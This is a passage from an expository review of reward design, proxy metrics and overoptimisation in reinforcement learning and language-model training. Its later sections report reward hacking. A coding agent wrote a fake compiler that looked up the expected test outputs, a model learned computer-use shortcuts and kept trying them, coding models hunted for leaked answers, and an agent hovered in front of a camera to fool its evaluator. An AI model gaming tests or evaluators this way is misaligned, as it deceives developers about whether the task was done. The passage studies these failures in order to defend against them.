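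Robot experiments also show that the amount of training data matters. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a learned scorer chose between noisy versions of an action for opening a drawer. A single noisy action earned an average return of 755. When the scorer had learned from 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 or more candidates reduced the return to 530. With 2,000 comparisons, choosing by score beat the single action at every number of candidates tested. Accuracy on held-out data did not guarantee that the chosen actions would work. A scorer that used camera images ranked new pairs about as well as one that used the simulator's state, but an intensive search for actions it scored highly opened the drawer in only one of ten runs.

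A flawed proxy can also help on average while doing serious harm in particular tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulator with deliberate errors to choose a robot arm's actions in 60 tasks. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator. On one task, handing over a soda, completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. This is weak evidence on its own, because each setting had only ten runs and the researchers chose the task because it showed the effect. They also tested a filter that rejected every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The filter still let through unsafe actions that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe, which affected 95 decisions with five candidates and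 161 with 75.

More cautious selection can help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of school mathematics problems, accuracy with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, while a pessimistic version kept improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that the performance of a version that stays close to the original policy does not decline as n grows. Instead of always choosing the highest score, Khattar and colleagues chose at random, with the choice weighted towards high scores. At the best settings, safe completion rose by about four percentage points for two types of simulator error but only about one for the third.

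### What a known metric changes

A designer with a known metric can measure the gap between the learned reward and the metric by running the current policy and calculating J directly. When people's preferences are the true objective, each such check requires more human judgements. Checking matters because the accuracy of a reward is a poor guide to the policy it will produce. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models on 13 reward models each. Even their improved measures of accuracy had a correlation of less than 0.4 with the gain in true reward.

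The simplest safeguard is to score the policy regularly on the metric itself during training and compare that curve with the learned reward's. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a hand-written proxy that rewarded legal answers for citations, legal terms and length. The proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%. Most answers grew until they reached the length limit, which cut off the line where the model had to state its conclusion. During training, they also logged a score of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The final results correspond to a fall in that score from only about 0.10 to 0.03, because the model stopped giving wrong answers as well as correct ones. Anyone watching that score could easily have missed the collapse in accuracy.

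If the curves diverge, the designer can refit the reward to the policy's new trajectories, as LR4GPM does throughout training. In the three-outcome example, scoring a few more runs that end in C would lower its learned reward. Once that reward falls below 0.62, the same optimisation leads to A. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

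βd log k

to the final gold score. Going from one round to four therefore adds as much as going from four to 16. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated refitting and found that overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. However, some ways of choosing the starting policy for the next round failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

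The designer can also stop training when the metric peaks. Without access to the true score, a stopping rule has to be pessimistic. One such rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) prevented a decline in every test but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A designer with access to the true score can train past the peak, see the decline and return to the best saved version, or *checkpoint*. For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues use true scores to find the best value of n, which is easy when the curve has only one turning point. The curve isn't guaranteed to have only one in policy training, so saving checkpoints throughout is safer than stopping at the first dip.

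Returning to a checkpoint recovers only policies that training has already produced. In the three-outcome example, the best checkpoint scores 0.79. A policy that always produced A would score 0.9, but reaching it requires a better reward.

### The cost and noise of scoring

Each safeguard requires extra runs, and detecting small differences takes many of them. Suppose one policy succeeds in 90% of runs and another in 92%. For this difference to be twice its standard error, the designer has to run each policy about 1,600 times. If a run takes a minute on a real robot, comparing the two policies takes more than two days.

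Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. A policy that fails catastrophically once in a thousand runs will show no failures in a 100-run test about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3,000 runs. Testing every checkpoint this thoroughly is seldom practical, so a learned reward that slightly favours a rare disaster can go uncorrected through many rounds of scoring and refitting.

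Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose eight versions of the delivery robot's policy all have a true average of 16 parcels per shift, with a standard deviation of 3, and the operator tests each for 20 shifts. The standard error of each measured average is 3/√20 = 0.67 parcels. The highest of the eight is typically about 1.4 standard errors too high, so the winner appears to deliver about 17 parcels per shift. With 16 versions, the bias is about 1.8 standard errors. Khalaf and colleagues compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

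In this example, only the reported score is wrong, since all eight policies are equally good. The choice of policy also gets worse when some candidates have noisier scores than others, because an erratic policy is more likely to score exceptionally well than a reliable one of the same quality. To correct the inflated score, researchers can test the winner again on new runs and report only those results, as Metoyer did with rewards found by search.

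New runs should also come from new test conditions. If the operator tests every checkpoint on the same 20 recorded shifts, selection will favour policies that suit those shifts. Gao and colleagues describe this kind of overfitting as a special case of overoptimisation, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

### Whether selecting by the metric solves the problem

Methods that search for an optimal reward avoid the main danger because they evaluate each reward by the policy it produces. If the learned reward from the three-outcome example were one of Eureka's candidates, the search would train a policy on it, measure a score of 0.4 and rank almost any other candidate above it. These methods can still choose a candidate that scored well by chance, or overfit to the test conditions. They can also discard a useful reward if they score only the final policy, because an earlier checkpoint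 may have been much better.

Selection during training gives weaker protection. If the learned reward is so misleading that every update is harmful, even LR4GPM's best candidate policy lowers the score. Including the unchanged policy among the candidates would prevent this, except for errors caused by noise.

RUDDER protects against this differently. It applies a correction at the end of each run, so a policy can raise its expected return only by raising the expected metric. This requires a true score for every training run, which is practical when the metric is a count of parcels but not when it comes from a slow simulation.

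### Whether training on the metric is safer

Training directly on the metric removes the gap between reward and metric. *CriticHack* (2026) compares the two approaches on a robot policy for opening a particular drawer. Training on a learned visual reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Both outcomes replaced attempts that made little progress. Training on the simulator's signal for task completion raised only the success rate.

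However, the metric can be hard to learn from even when it is correct. The usual difficulty is that it is too sparse or noisy. Shang and colleagues identify another problem, which can occur even with exact gradients. In their simplest setting, each output has a *logit*, a number that determines its probability, and training raises the logit at a rate equal to

(probability of the output) × (its advantage).

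Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the best output has an advantage of 1.44 and the mediocre one has an advantage of 1.24. The mediocre output's logit rises 26 times as fast (0.372 versus 0.0144). The policy soon produces little else, and learning almost stops because nearly every output earns the same reward.

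Changing the mediocre output's reward to −1 makes the reward less accurate but lets the policy move directly towards the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the initial policy produces the best output rarely enough. To use this deliberately, a designer would need to know which outputs are mediocre, or at least what score to treat as too low.

In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, whether it was safer to train on the metric or a proxy depended on the task. The model had to write answers that met two constraints, and the metric was 1 if an answer met both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the model sometimes learned only the easier one from a proxy that gave 0.5 for each, but learned both from the metric. In other cases with a similar imbalance, it learned both constraints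 from partial rewards and failed to learn them from the metric.

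## When the metric departs from what the designer wants

A reward learned from a metric inherits the metric's mistakes. The approach therefore depends on three assumptions: that a designer who cannot write a good reward can still write a good metric, that the metric covers what matters, and that it remains a good measure when an algorithm optimises it hard. LR4GPM starts from the first assumption, since Qian and colleagues suppose that the metric comes with the problem description.

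### Whether a metric is easier to write than a reward

The main argument for this assumption is that a metric only has to define success, while a reward also has to guide learning. The metric can therefore be computed at the end of a run. Most of the experts who wrote rewards for Hungry-Thirsty went wrong by judging each state on its own, and a designer who scores whole runs avoids that mistake. Many fields also have a metric already, such as the Sharpe ratio, which investors used long before anyone trained an agent to trade.

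*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Two well-known failures from its collection, which had about 60 examples at the time, show how far the argument applies.

In the first case, researchers wanted an agent to finish a boat race as fast as possible and gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. A reward search that used finishing time as its metric for ranking policies would have rejected this reward.

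In the second case, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. This reward was meant to describe the finished result, so using it as a metric would have produced the same flip. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller description would also require the red block to be the right way up and aligned with the top of the blue one, but a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

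They add that judging whether an outcome has been achieved is often easier than specifying it. This supports using human judges more than it supports using formulas, because anyone can see that a flipped block has not been stacked, but the person writing a metric has to anticipate the flip and rule it out.

### What the driving score leaves out

Even a carefully written metric can have gaps. The DAI driving competition's formula has no term for near misses or harsh braking, and a crash affects the score only by preventing the car from completing its mission. The table applies the formula to cars that behave the same way on every run. Its values are based on the assumptions that the distance driven before a crash counts, as the definition suggests, and that moving cars are on average W/5 from the centre of the lane, where W is half the road's width.

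| Behaviour | Completion × time saved | Lane position | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked in the centre of the lane | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Crashes halfway | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Stops safely after 90% of the route | 0 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Crashes after 95% of the route | 0 | 0.08 | 0.475 | 0.56 |
| Finishes in half the permitted time | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

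The metric ranks a car that crashes halfway through the route above one that stays parked, the same mistake Knox found in seven of nine published driving rewards. It still gives the highest score to a car that finishes safely, so the flaw would not affect a perfect driver. But a policy that cannot yet finish scores higher by driving on and crashing than by stopping.

### Human ratings of high-scoring policies

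*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small study of whether high scores correspond to the behaviour people want. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of policies from BIRD's reward searches. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and, except on MuJoCo, naturalness (whether it did the task as they expected). The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark's scores for the same clips, both from 0 to 1.

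| Benchmark | Clips | Average score | Average rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The two lowest correlations have different explanations. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the patient. The raters may well have been wrong. On HumanoidBench, they were much harsher than the benchmark because the score rewarded upright forward movement that they did not regard as walking or crawling.

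Nine HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the simulator's built-in reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. This result means little by itself, because 70 of the raters' 73 naturalness ratings on that benchmark were the lowest possible. Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand are stronger evidence. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. The score itself therefore rewards unnatural movement, so the problem is not just an oddity of training.

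Some designers might accept a robot that hops, but none would accept the policy that learned to scratch a patient's itch, because at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, about the weight of a 300 kg object. This policy also earned at least 75% of the built-in reward.

The study is too small to show how common such failures are. Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the study's purpose, though not which method had produced each clip. They both rated completion on only 24 clips and naturalness on only 17. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. Only two tasks came from HumanoidBench.

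The worst failures also occurred when a dense, hand-written reward served as the metric. On Meta-World, where the metric was a simple test of success, scores and ratings agreed well. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using a simulator's reward as a metric than against using metrics that measure outcomes.

### Programs that pass their tests

Software tests do measure outcomes, and language models can exploit them too. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group rows, while a hidden one does both in a single query. The researchers measured

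Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

A program that meets the written specification should pass both the visible and hidden tests, so Δ, the gap between the two pass rates, should be zero. The agents' programs passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed hidden ones. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones because its features worked only in isolation. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation.

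In the most extreme case, the agent wrote a C "compiler" that compiled nothing and instead looked up the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search selected the table for its higher visible score.

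Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most gaps came from programs that were incomplete or failed in unusual cases, so Δ measures ordinary bugs as well as gaming. Both mislead a developer who relies on the visible score.

In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checks only the last pair. A model that works out the last pair and guesses the other five earns full reward every time. Because each pair has four possible values, its whole answer is right only about once in 1,024 attempts.

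A shortcut and a correct method that earn the same reward have the same advantage, so training can favour the shortcut just because it is more common at the start. Under Shang and colleagues' formula, the shortcut's logit rises ten times as fast as the correct method's if the shortcut starts with a probability of 10% and the correct method with 1%.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation of reward hacking in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. An evaluator gives many different behaviours the same score, and strong optimisation finds the easiest one. They point out that people often trust program-checked rewards because the checks are objective, but checking the final answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

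Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use tasks in training accidentally rewarded unintended ways around an obstacle. The model then tried similar shortcuts in other computer-use tasks. Staff discovered the problem by reading training runs. The report also states that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, so a small share of flawed tasks taught a bad habit even though the overall rate of cheating was low.

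*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether frontier coding models look for shortcuts even where none will work. In an environment with no leaked answers, nearly every model still searched for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that did leak answers, but the experiment can't establish where the behaviour came from.

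### Why better searches may widen the gap

A flaw in a metric does no harm until a policy exploits it, and a larger search is more likely to produce such a policy. Suppose one candidate reward in a hundred leads to a policy that exploits a flaw and outscores every policy that doesn't. An engineer who tries five rewards has a 5% chance of trying such a reward. The chance rises to 33% with 40 candidates and 98% with 400, the number Eureka trained per task. The search then selects such a reward because its policy scores highest on the metric.

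Krakovna and colleagues similarly argue that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that stronger reward searches will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

The SpecBench results suggest that more search may widen the gap between performance on visible and hidden tests, while a more capable model may narrow it. Further search did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. Stronger models had smaller gaps than weaker ones, even though both passed nearly all the visible tests.

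Automation also removes a check that hand-engineering includes. An engineer usually watches a policy before revising its reward, and would probably notice a robot hopping backwards regardless of its score. BIRD's searches trained more than 50,000 policies, and people watched a few hundred clips of them.

### Ways to repair a metric

The obvious remedy is a richer metric, which Zhao and colleagues tried by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap between visible and hidden test results fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task. It grew by 25 points on the compiler task, as the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands, and barely changed on several others. The added tests helped when the agent could do the work but had no incentive to do it.

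The designer can also add constraints. A limit on force would have ruled out the scratching policy without requiring the designer to decide how much force a successful scratch is worth. But each limit covers only a danger that somebody has foreseen, and a strict limit may be impossible to express exactly with a scalar reward.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, uses constraints to protect its tests. For example, an agent earns nothing if its program fails to build or runs fewer tests than it should, so it cannot pass by preventing tests from running. During development, the researchers attacked their own verifiers with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work. Such testing takes skilled labour and finds only the weaknesses the attackers think of.

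*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes another limit of outcome tests, which can show that a change to a program works but not that the agent produced it legitimately. The researchers closed known leaks, which made several shortcuts less rewarding. They also built a system to monitor agents during a run, since an agent may still attempt a shortcut that no longer earns reward.

A designer can also keep a second metric out of training and use it only as a check. Assistax has a separate reward that represents a patient's preferences, and the scratching policy scored poorly on it. On HumanoidBench, average forward speed would reveal a robot that rocks in place, though not necessarily one that hops backwards. The second metric must catch failures that the first misses, and it stops being an independent check once the designer uses it to choose policies. A good score is evidence only about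 what the second metric covers. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap on their hidden tests does not prove a program correct.

Human review can catch problems that nobody thought to measure. In BIRD, it revealed incorrect task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome. But neither human reviewers nor BIRD's vision-language judge can see how hard a robot is pressing. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent fooled its human evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

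Review is also slow, and reviewers' confidence may not be a good guide to which clips need a second look. In BIRD, low-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.27 on average and medium-confidence ratings by 0.32. The gap between these averages is well within the margin of error.

### Treating the metric as evidence

An agent can treat its objective as incomplete evidence of what the designer wants, rather than repair it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) developed this idea for hand-written rewards. It addresses the designer's limits, whereas the optimal reward problem changes the reward because of the agent's limits.

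The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w̃ is the set of weights in the stated reward and w\* the set the designer really wants, then

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃).

Here φ̃ describes the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the original environment, such as the average number of squares of each terrain a robot crosses. The constant β represents the designer's skill. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w\*.

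In the paper's example, Lavaland, a robot crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer's map has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the stated reward provides no evidence about lava's true weight. Weights of 1, 0 and −10 fit equally well. Suppose the robot later finds a shortcut that saves 2 points of travel but crosses one square of lava. The shortcut is worth 3, 2 and −8 points under those weights, respectively. A robot that plans for the worst plausible case takes the longer route.

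In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had provided no way to identify lava and the robots had to rely on raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when the robot first classified each square as one of the familiar terrains.

The same reasoning applies to metrics. If an operator has only seen a delivery robot use pavements, the parcel count is not evidence that the robot is allowed to cut across a building site.

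Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would also avoid a pleasant surprise, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest asking the designer about unfamiliar cases, which brings back some of the human work. The calculation involves solving a planning problem for many possible rewards, one of which has to be close to the true reward. The experiments used only linear rewards, and the model does not allow for designers who make systematic errors.

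Inverse reward design can protect against unfamiliar situations, but not against a metric that was wrong from the start. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the method's assumption that the stated reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the environment for which the designer chose it. HumanoidBench's score violates this assumption, because backward hopping earns a high score in the simulator the score was written for. One version of the method treats the behaviour that the stated reward produces as demonstrations, so it would count the hopping as evidence of what the designer wanted.

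### Correcting an explicit metric

The best defence of metrics is that people can find and fix their errors. Researchers used the verifier from *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, as a reward. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led a language-model judge inside the verifier to accept wrong answers. Adding one general style check stopped this. The researchers also test the verifier by altering a correct series of actions, in ways that should or should not make it wrong, and checking whether the verifier's verdict is right.

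A hand-written reward is also code that people can read and test, but a metric has the advantage of only having to define success. If an engineer adds a penalty for backward hopping to the reward, it also changes how the agent learns, and the robot may stop moving altogether. If the penalty goes into the metric instead, an algorithm can look for a new reward that guides the agent. The correction also applies to every later reward and learner that the designer judges by that metric.

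Somebody has to notice an error before it can be corrected, and each correction may require another compute-intensive search. Fixing the error also doesn't undo what a policy has already learned. Anthropic removed the flawed computer-use tasks only from later training runs, and Mythos 5.1 still tried the unintended shortcut in every run of a test designed to detect it.
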